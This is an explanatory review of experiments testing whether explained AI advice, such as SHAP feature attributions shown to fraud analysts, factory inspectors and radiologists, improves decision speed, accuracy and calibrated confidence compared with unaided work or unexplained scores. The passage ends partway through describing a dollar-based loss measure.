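# Does transparent AI assistance improve human task speed and appropriate confidence compared with working unaided?

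## What is compared, and how are speed and appropriate confidence measured?

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to them. Fraud departments use these aids on card payments, and hospitals use them on scans and heart traces. Most rely on a machine-learning model, a program fitted to many past cases that is usually too complicated for its users to follow. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give users reasons for a prediction, such as the words in a message, the patch of an image or the details of a payment that led to it.

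Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described a doctor who reads a prediction of flu together with the symptoms behind it. They hoped the doctor could use medical knowledge to judge whether those symptoms support the prediction, and accept or reject it accordingly. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, also hoped that explanations would save people time by pointing them to the information that counted most in the model's output. Both hopes can be tested, but the results can depend on what the researcher compares and how they measure time and confidence.

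### One payment, three screens

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large merchant handles online card payments. A model gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments scoring under 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those scoring above 617, about 3%. A payment with a score in between, such as 560, goes to a fraud analyst, who can approve it, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

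An analyst working unaided sees only the case data: the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the browser type, the location of the internet connection and the card's history. With opaque assistance, the same page also shows the score, 560, without reasons. Transparent assistance adds the reasons, which in the fraud experiments were a list of the six inputs that had moved the score most, in red if they had pushed it towards fraud and in green if they had pushed it away.

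The case data stays on the screen throughout, so the analyst can always ignore the AI and work as before. Even an unaided analyst gets some information from the model, because they know that a payment reaches them only if its score was neither very low nor very high. They know this in all three conditions, so it does not bias the comparison between them, but an analyst at a shop with no model would face a different mix of payments.

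### What the explanation contains

The red and green list is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, distinguishes feature attributions from counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the case that would have altered the prediction, and from example-based explanations, which show similar past cases.

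A feature attribution starts from a base score, usually the model's average output, and adds a contribution for each input until it reaches the score for the case at hand. For the payment above, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Base score (average over all payments) | 310 |
| Shipping address differs from billing address | +160 |
| Billing email first used two days ago | +120 |
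| Four minutes since the card's last payment | +90 |
| Customer account three years old | −60 |
| Connection comes from the billing city | −40 |
| Ordinary choice of items | −30 |
| All other inputs together | +10 |
| Final score | 560 |

The analyst would see the six named inputs but not the row for all other inputs. In practice, that row can cover many inputs. The model that Jesus and colleagues studied had 111 inputs available, so a list of six left out 105.

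Several methods produce such numbers. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how each one changes the expected output. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), works on neural networks. It compares the network's response to the case with its response to a neutral reference input, then passes the difference back through the layers until every input has a share.

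SHAP averages over orders because inputs interact. Suppose a cruder fraud model has only two inputs and an average score of 300. A mismatched address alone takes the score to 400, a new email address alone takes it to 350, and the two together take it to 550. If SHAP reveals the address first, the address earns 100 points. If the email comes first, the address earns 200, the step from 350 to 550. Its contribution is the average, 150. The email earns 50 or 150 in the same way, so its contribution is 100, and 300 + 150 + 100 gives 550, the model's output exactly. In symbols,

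f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where f(x) is the output for the case x, φ₀ is the base score and each other φ is the contribution of one of the M inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing out the score keeps this sum exact and also meets two further conditions: an absent input gets nothing, and an input never loses credit when a change to the model leaves its effect as large as before or larger. Exact calculation is too slow for most models, so in practice SHAP values are often approximations.

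LIME's weights come from a fit to nearby cases, so they may not add up exactly to the model's output. DeepLIFT's contributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for a reference input, which somebody has to choose. Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image as the reference for handwritten digits, and they advise drawing on expert knowledge of the subject for harder problems. Two methods can therefore give different reasons for the same score. On the real fraud model, Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP shared 53% of its listed inputs with TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. A finding that explanations helped or hurt therefore applies to the particular explanations tested, not to explanations in general.

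Here, a "feature" is an input the person can see, such as a shipping address or a stretch of a heart trace. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use the word for patterns in a network's internal activity. Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar distinction: a text classifier may compute with long lists of numbers that nobody could read, but its explanation should list words. In the fraud experiments, the researchers rewrote each input in ordinary language and converted seconds to days.

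A contribution describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of its test posts right. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Anyone who reads those words can tell that the classifier learned an accidental pattern in its training data. If they had seen only the prediction and the 94% accuracy, they would have had good reason to believe the prediction.

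### The advice effect and the explanation effect

Transparent assistance gives the analyst two new things at once, the score and the reasons for it. Write U, O and T for the average result under unaided work, opaque assistance and transparent assistance. The result can be seconds per case, the share of correct decisions or stated confidence. Then

T − U = (O − U) + (T − O).

The left side is the total effect of transparent assistance. The first bracket is the advice effect, which is the effect of showing the score without reasons. The second is the explanation effect, which is the effect of adding reasons for someone who already has the score.

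Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts take 60 seconds per payment unaided, 40 with the score, and 48 with the score and an explanation. The score saves 20 seconds and the explanation adds 8, for a total saving of 12. A researcher who ran only the first and last conditions would correctly report the 12-second saving, but might then recommend explanations, even though removing them would save another 8 seconds. The total saving would also be 12 seconds if the score saved 2 and the explanation saved 10. Without the opaque condition, which shows only the score, the researcher can't separate the two effects, however much data the other conditions provide. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise this objection to an experiment with anaesthetists, which compared a warning system that included explanations with the doctors' own judgement but never tested the warning by itself.

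An experiment that compares only opaque and transparent assistance can measure the explanation effect, but it can't show whether people would have done better alone. Haag's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, therefore separates the comparison of explained AI with no AI (4,589 participants) from the comparison of explained AI with plain AI (7,706 participants). Since the two pools differ, subtracting one average from the other gives only a rough estimate of the advice effect. The total effect is relevant to a hospital with no AI, while the explanation effect is relevant to a merchant whose analysts already see a score.

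Comparing AI assistance with and without explanations is fair only if the advice is equally good in both conditions. An experiment on visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows one way to do this. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer, and others saw the answer with an explanation, either in words or as a heat map over the image. The AI varied from group to group, so the researchers picked puzzles on which it got six right and four wrong in every assisted group. Otherwise, a difference in the AI's accuracy could have been mistaken for an effect of the explanation. With only 20 people per group, small differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

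The explanation effect may arise because the analyst uses the list's information about the payment, or because any list at all makes them slow down and look again. Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo conditions to distinguish these possibilities. In one, the explanation named inputs picked at random. In the other, it named useless inputs, such as the last two digits of the internet address or the seconds in the time of purchase. If a real explanation does no better than these placebos, its content is not causing the effect.

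### From computation to the real job

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations into three levels. The cheapest tests involve no human participants. A researcher might compute how closely LIME's simple sum follows the fraud model on payments similar to the one being explained. At the next level, lay people do a simplified task. They might see the red and green inputs and guess the model's output, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. At the top level, fraud analysts decide on real payments and the researcher scores their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation, though "deployment-style study" is a plainer name.

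The gap between the levels is wide. A lay person who can guess the score has learned something about the model, but guessing it is not part of an analyst's job, because the score is already on the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at that kind of guessing did not predict whether the explanations helped people do an actual task. Still, lay experiments are cheap enough to fill several groups with different people, and the researcher controls everything about the task. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found tasks that ranged from cancer images and loan approval to counting jellybeans and predicting what aliens like to eat. They accept the case for invented tasks, which let lay people take part and let researchers shut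 out confounding factors, but warn that the results may not carry over to real applications. That seems about right, since an experiment with aliens can show how an explanation might affect a reader but is poor evidence of how many seconds a fraud analyst would save.

Evidence from the top level is scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The search would miss papers that tested people but didn't use those terms, so the true share is probably higher, though Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would bring it to only 7%. The 128 papers include any kind of human test. Thirteen did not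 report how many people took part, some had only two or three experts, and many did little more than ask whether the explanation seemed explainable. Experiments that time professionals at their own work in all three conditions must be a small fraction of these.

The same shortage appears in narrower reviews. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) screened for healthcare papers that seemed to involve users and kept 274. On a full reading, 84 of these had no user study, and another 18 had tested people without the relevant knowledge. Further exclusions left 82. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice at the right times. Novices took part in 20, and people with experience of the field or of AI took part in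 two.

Deployment-style studies also tend to be small, because the professionals are few and busy. Each fraud experiment had three analysts, who were all that were available for that work. Amarasinghe and colleagues randomised payments instead of people, with 500 payments in each condition. This gives a fairly precise picture of how those three analysts worked, but other analysts might work differently, and adding payments would not reduce that uncertainty.

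### What the clock records

Decision time is the time from seeing a case to giving the final decision. Software can log both moments, but Jesus and colleagues called decision time the most volatile of their measures. It includes any delay from a slow connection or a distraction as well as the time spent thinking. A few very long times can also raise the average, so the researchers compared conditions with statistical tests that use the ranking of the times rather than their size.

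Measured speed also depends on when a decision counts as final. An analyst can finish quickly by passing a payment to a senior colleague, but the merchant still has to wait for a decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore added an assumed ten minutes for every payment passed up. This is sensible if the aim is to measure how long merchants wait, but each one-percentage-point rise in the share of payments passed up then adds six seconds to the average time, even if reading speed doesn't change.

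Practice is a larger worry, because people speed up as they get used to a task. The fraud experiments ran their conditions in a fixed order, first the data alone, then the score, then the explanations. Jesus and colleagues chose that order so that analysts could adapt to each new piece of information in turn. It also prevents analysts from learning which details the model tends to weigh from a few hundred explanations and then using that knowledge in an unaided session. But a fixed order mixes the effect of practice with the effect of the condition. Suppose, with the invented times of 60, 40 and 48 seconds, that practice alone takes 5 seconds off each successive stage. The recorded times would then be 60, 35 and 38 seconds. The advice would seem to save 25 seconds when it really saved 20, and the explanation would seem to add 3 seconds when it really added 8. Because practice makes later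 conditions look faster, a fixed order weakens a finding that the score sped people up and, if anything, strengthens a finding that explanations slowed them down. Tiredness or boredom would have the opposite effect.

The usual remedies are to vary the order from person to person or to give each condition to different people, as the puzzle experiment did. Neither helps much with only three analysts.

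The researcher's requests affect how much attention people give an explanation. If the instructions tell them to read it, the measured time includes reading that they might skip at work. Subtler cues could have the same effect. Jesus and colleagues, for example, asked analysts to rate each explanation after using it, which gave them a reason to read it. In interviews after the later experiment, one analyst described carefully checking the explanations against the data, while another had stopped using them when they did not make sense and got through payments faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts would have skipped at least some of the checking in live work. The opposite bias is also possible, because analysts had little time to get used to each kind of explanation, and the one who checked carefully expected to get faster as their trust in the explanations grew.

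Measured task time also depends on when the advice appears. In some experiments, people see the AI's advice together with the case. In others, they first decide alone, then see the advice and may change their answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step design and 4 used the one-step design (some used both). The two-step design is a poor way to measure speed because people have already read the case before they see the advice. The time they take over the second answer therefore leaves out most of the work, while the total time includes an unaided decision that the advice was supposed to shorten.

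### Confidence that fits

A person's confidence is appropriate when it matches how often they are right. To measure this, a researcher asks the person after each decision how likely they think it is to be correct. A perfectly calibrated person is right on 80% of the decisions they gave an 80% chance of being correct, and on 60% of those they gave a 60% chance.

The simplest summary measure is overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Somebody who is right 70% of the time and 85% confident on average is overconfident by 15 points, and a negative figure means underconfidence. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, call this quantity bias and contrast it with sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The contrast matters because zero overconfidence doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative.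 For example, an analyst might be right on 70% of payments and state 90% confidence on half of them and 50% on the other half, regardless of which decisions are correct. Mean confidence is 70%, so overconfidence is zero, but the analyst's confidence doesn't help identify which decisions to check.

The simplest measure of sensitivity is mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones. Lee and colleagues describe a more refined statistic from the psychology of perception, meta-d′. It tends to rise when the task gets easier for the person, so researchers often divide it by d′, which measures how well the person does the task. Without that correction, an AI that only makes people more accurate could seem to make them better at recognizing their own mistakes.

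An aid can raise both accuracy and confidence and still make calibration worse. In this invented example, analysts decide on 100 payments in each condition, and they are surer of their decisions on 50 of them than on the other 50.

| Condition | Less sure half: confidence / right | Surer half: confidence / right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence when right minus when wrong |
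|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | 60% / 58% | 84% / 82% | 70% | 72% | 2 points | 7 points |
| Opaque assistance | 78% / 74% | 90% / 86% | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Transparent assistance | 88% / 76% | 96% / 84% | 80% | 92% | 12 points | 1 point |

With transparent assistance, the analysts make 20 mistakes, compared with 30 when working unaided. Their accuracy rises by 10 points but their confidence rises by 20, leaving them 12 points too confident at every level of confidence. Comparison with the opaque condition shows that the advice produced the whole gain in accuracy, while the explanation only added 8 points of confidence.

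The effect of that depends on how people act on their confidence. Suppose the analysts pass every payment on which they are less than 80% confident to a senior colleague who is always right. Unaided, they pass on 50 payments, including 21 of their 30 mistakes, so 9 get through. With the score alone, 7 mistakes get through. With transparent assistance, they make only 20 mistakes but pass on nothing, so all 20 get through.

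Many experiments do not ask people to state their confidence as a percentage. The fraud analysts rated theirs from 1 to 5, and a 5 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right. Researchers can use such ratings to see whether confidence rose or fell, and can measure sensitivity by comparing the ratings on right and wrong decisions, but they cannot calculate how overconfident people were.

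### Confidence in oneself, trust in the AI, and reliance

Suppose the analyst declines the payment and gives themselves an 85% chance of being right. That figure measures self-confidence in their own decision. Their rating of how dependable the fraud model is measures trust, which is an attitude towards the AI. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the AI's advice in a particular case. The three often rise and fall together, but they can diverge. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An analyst who overrules the model because its reasons look silly may be very sure of themselves and trust the model less than before. Lee and colleagues point to experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in an AI's advice without making their decisions more accurate.

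Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* scored the two separately, as agreement with the AI's correct answers and recovery from its incorrect ones. With six correct AI answers and four incorrect ones, someone who always copies the AI scores 100% on agreement and 0% on recovery, and gets 60% of the puzzles right. Someone who accepts five of the correct answers and solves two of the puzzles the AI got wrong gets 70% right. Counting only how often people agreed with the AI would rank the copier higher.

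A person who gives the same answer as the AI may have reached it alone, so agreement does not prove reliance. The two-step design, in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, is better for measuring reliance because researchers can see who changed their answer. It is worse for measuring speed, so researchers who want both measures have to compromise or run the task both ways.

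Reliance is even harder to measure in the fraud case. A score of 560 falls in the range where the merchant does not let the model decide, so it is unclear whether the score counts as advice. An analyst's decision to approve or decline the payment therefore doesn't clearly show whether they followed the AI. Over-reliance is much easier to count when the AI gives a specific answer, such as a diagnosis or the solution to a puzzle.

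## Does showing the AI's reasons make decisions more accurate?

A faster or more confident decision is an improvement only if it is at least as accurate as before. An analyst could clear a queue of payments quickly by approving them all, and could be perfectly calibrated while guessing if they said each time that they were guessing. Accuracy is also the outcome that researchers have been able to pool across many experiments.

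### The pooled experiments

Haag pooled 27 articles in which people classified cases, and measured the share of decisions they got right. Haag included only experiments in which each person worked in a single condition, to avoid practice effects. This excluded designs like that of the fraud experiments. Haag did not pool decision time or confidence, so the results don't show whether explanations made people faster or better calibrated.

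People with explained AI did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people with unexplained AI by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16).

These figures are standardised mean differences. Each is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals within a group differ. This puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale. If individuals' accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.52 amounts to about five more correct decisions in every hundred, and 0.09 to about one. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained AI will outscore a random person with no AI about 64% of the time, but one with unexplained AI only about 53% of the time.

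The intervals describe uncertainty about the average effect, and effects on particular tasks can lie far outside them. Haag measured this spread with I², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what chance differences between samples would produce. I² was 86% for the comparison with no AI, so the benefit of explained AI differs a lot between experiments. For the comparison with unexplained AI it was 50%, but excluding five unusual results out of 68 lowered it to 15% and barely changed the average, which became 0.10. Most of the experiments are thus compatible with a small benefit from explanations, while a handful found something quite different.

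The small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study for flaws that could bias its result, such as a poorly described method of random assignment. Explanations seemed to add 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The interval for the low-risk studies ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so explanations may add nothing. The comparison with no AI doesn't have this weakness, because its low-risk studies found a larger effect (0.62) than the rest (0.37).

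Feature attributions, such as the red and green lists in the fraud experiments, added 0.11 over unexplained AI (0.02 to 0.19). Example-based explanations added 0.07 and counterfactual explanations subtracted 0.02, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Chance could easily account for the differences between the three averages, so this isn't good evidence that feature attributions work and the others don't.

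*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found similar averages earlier, from only nine articles. The effect of AI help with explanations was 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) over no help and 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) over AI help without explanations. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two meta-analyses share some experiments. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of unexplained AI. The main change is that Haag's larger pool gives a much narrower interval around the effect of adding explanations.

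Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect of adding explanations to AI advice in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. A hospital or merchant that adds explanations to its own system could therefore see anything from a serious loss of accuracy to a large gain.

Both meta-analyses compare groups of people with each other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applies a harder test by comparing a person working with an AI to whichever of the two does better alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

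The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which an AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

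Explanations are supposed to help with that decision, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between human-AI combinations with explanations and those without. If explanations reliably helped, the combinations that included them should have performed better.

### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to work out the most that an explanation could be worth. They imagine an ideal decision-maker, who in the fraud case would know exactly how often each combination of details goes with fraud. Given some information V, this ideal analyst works out the probability of fraud and picks the action with the best expected payoff. Their average payoff is

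R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ],

where v is the particular information they receive, s is the truth (fraud or not), a is the action, and u(a, s) is the payoff from that action when s is true. Write X for the case data, Ŷ for the AI's output and Z for the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation does not help the ideal analyst, because the software computed it from the case data and the AI's output, both of which the analyst already has. If the case data include every input the model uses, the AI's output does not help them either.

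Real analysts fall short of this ideal, so an explanation can still help them, but only if it adds something they haven't already taken in. It might point out a detail that they overlooked or gave too little weight. It might also reveal an input that the model uses but the screen doesn't show, a case the proof doesn't cover.

In an invented example, approving every payment would be correct 60% of the time, analysts who see the score are correct 75% of the time, and an ideal analyst would be correct 85% of the time. Explanations could then raise the analysts' accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and only if they helped analysts use everything they had missed. If the analysts already give a mismatched address its full weight, showing a red bar beside it won't make them more accurate.

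This account predicts that explanations will help most when people interpret the case poorly and the explanation contains something they missed. Guo and colleagues checked this against two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value of the information in the text, so they had a lot of room to improve. Heatmaps that highlighted the words behind the AI's output raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

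In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Most readers can tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. None of the four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, raised accuracy by more than 1 point, and some lowered it slightly.

In the hotel review task, heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points compared with 10 for the real heatmaps, and the intervals around the two estimates overlap. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, but they may have made people read more carefully or made them more willing to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. Either way, much of the real heatmaps' benefit may have had little to do with which words they highlighted.

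A stronger test is to build an explanation around what people miss. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses from six details, and then to guess again after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers made two of the details, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, hard for people to use by relabelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales, but the AI could use both.

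One group of participants saw only the AI's estimate. A second group also saw a SHAP value for each detail, and a third saw the SHAP values with highlights on the details that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses. The researchers identified those details using guesses they had collected from other people beforehand.

The estimate alone cut people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding ordinary SHAP values did not improve on this (5.88 points), while adding the highlights increased the cut to 6.94 points. When the highlights came from a second AI that was about as accurate but did not use the two disguised details, the cut was only 5.31 points, as the theory would predict. This is good evidence that an explanation can help by supplying what people lack, but the researchers created the gap themselves. Somebody designing a fraud system would have to find out what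 analysts miss, using a record of the decisions they make without the AI.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested ordinary explanations. They gave eight loan applications to each of 288 people, most of whom had little experience of lending. One group worked unaided, one saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in testing, and four more saw all of this plus an explanation, with a different kind for each group. Cau and Spano predicted that feature attributions, shown as SHAP charts, would produce the most accurate decisions.

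The result leaned that way but was not statistically significant. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the charts made no difference, was 0.035, above the 0.01 limit Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactual explanations came closer, at 0.015, but also missed the limit. Cau and Spano still credit counterfactuals with improving accuracy, partly because of a later exploratory analysis. That claim needs a new experiment, especially since counterfactuals added nothing to accuracy on average across the studies Haag pooled.

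The experiment was a hard test for any kind of AI assistance. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 83% accurate in testing, but chose eight cases of which it got only five right. Participants averaged about 52% accuracy, lower than the 62.5% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

The groups, of about 48 people each, were also too small to detect an explanation effect as small as the one Haag found. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 between two groups requires roughly 1,900 people in each. Most single experiments are far too small to tell a slight benefit from none, which may be one reason they seem to contradict one another.

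### Tasks on which explanations help

A small average effect can include large gains on some tasks and losses on others. Defenders of explanations can also reasonably argue that the pooled experiments often used tasks, explanations or conditions that made a benefit unlikely.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame a lack of feedback. People who never find out whether their decisions were right can't learn when the AI's reasons indicate that its answer is right. Berger and colleagues found that some participants saw the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

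When people had both explanations and feedback, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone, by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

The idea is plausible, but only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so some other feature of those experiments could explain the difference.

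The accuracy of the explanations also matters. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes an experiment with an AI that recognised activities in videos. People who saw accurate explanations made fewer errors and took less time than people who had no AI or an AI that gave only answers. The answers alone brought no significant benefit, and people who saw inaccurate explanations did worse than those who saw no explanations.

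*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that explanations can make professionals more accurate. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw the AI's heatmap of possible defects. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

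The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed. Someone who passes everything scores 50%, even if most items are sound.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers: defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
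| Radiologists: X-rays with lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

The 200 boards included 28 defective ones. At these rates, a worker with only the score would miss about five defects and reject about eight good boards. A worker with the heatmap would miss about two defects and reject about one good board. If the two groups in each experiment were about equal in size, the gains in balanced accuracy were roughly 1.0 standard deviation for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, both far above Haag's average of 0.09.

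The heatmaps helped the two professions in different ways. The workers accepted correct advice more often and overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions (96.9% with heatmaps, 86.4% without). The radiologists caught no more lesions with heatmaps than without, and their gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. They accepted correct advice more often (82.1% with heatmaps, 72.4% without) but overruled wrong advice slightly less often (50.8% with, 57.7% without).

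With a heatmap on a circuit board, the worker can compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. The defect is visible in the photograph, but a person with about ten seconds per image can easily overlook it, so Guo and colleagues' theory allows for this kind of help. The heatmap arguably does more than explain the score, because it also shows where the defect is, which is useful in itself. A fraud analyst who learns that a mismatched address raised the score can confirm the mismatch, but that doesn't establish whether the payment is fraudulent.

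Expertise seems to have mattered less than the task. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with non-experts from an online marketplace, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7-point gain among factory workers.

The explanations had a large effect, but neither experiment had an unaided group, so we can't tell how much the professionals improved on working alone. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done by itself, and overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions, compared with 1.4% for workers with the heatmap. Part of the heatmap's benefit may therefore have come from helping workers avoid misusing an unexplained score, a problem unaided workers wouldn't have had.

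The improvement came without a measurable loss of speed. Workers took an average of 4.88 seconds per image with the heatmap and 5.01 without it, while radiologists took 10.29 and 10.71 seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. These averages exclude six workers and two radiologists who exceeded the 35-minute limit, so they provide little information about how the heatmap affected the slowest people.

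## Did explanations save fraud analysts time?

Senoner and colleagues had no unaided group, so they couldn't test whether explained advice is quicker than no advice. The two fraud experiments allow that comparison because the analysts worked in all three conditions. The score made them faster in both experiments. Explanations made no clear difference to speed in the first experiment, but in the second, which was closer to the real job, two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts down.

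### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments with scores in the range that the merchant sends to people for review. Half were fraudulent, so an analyst who guessed would be right about half the time. Three analysts, all experienced users of the system, could approve or decline each payment but could not pass it to a senior colleague. Together they reviewed 200 payments with the data only, 200 with the score, and 300 with each of three explanation methods.

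| | Time per payment | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 59.5 s | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% |
| Score | 44.6 s | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% |
| Score and LIME | 50.3 s | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 43.0 s | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% |
| Score and SHAP | 45.7 s | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

The model's score saved analysts 15 seconds per payment, a quarter of the unaided time, but their accuracy fell to about that of a coin toss. The evidence for the fall is fairly weak (p = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because every payment had a score near the model's decision threshold, where its predictions are least certain.

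Explanations appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy while adding little time, but no explanation method differed from the score alone by a statistically significant amount in either time or accuracy. With SHAP, analysts took one second longer than with the score alone and made about nine more correct decisions in every hundred. The experiment also differed from the analysts' normal work in ways that could matter. For example, far fewer than half of the payments they normally review are fraudulent, and they can normally pass a payment on.

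### A loss measured in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, ran the second experiment with the same three analysts and new payments. They kept the fraud rate at about 15%, the true rate among reviewed payments, and let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They used 500 payments in each condition and added the placebo lists of random or irrelevant inputs.

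Accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is this rare. Somebody who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. Accuracy also gives a $20 payment the same weight as a $2,000 one, and treats a lost sale as being as bad as a successful fraud. The researchers therefore used a measure they call percent dollar regret, which is the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the values they chose, it comes to

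loss = (0.8 × D + 3 × F) / (4 × G),

where D is the dollar value of the genuine payments that analysts declined, F is the value of the frauds they approved, and G is the value of all the genuine payments.

The 4 stands for the sale plus the customer's later purchases, which the researchers assumed to be worth three times as much as the sale. Declining a genuine payment carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, so it costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount, because the merchant refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and may attract more fraud or penalties from the card processors. The researchers also assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly, so passing a payment to them takes time but loses no money.

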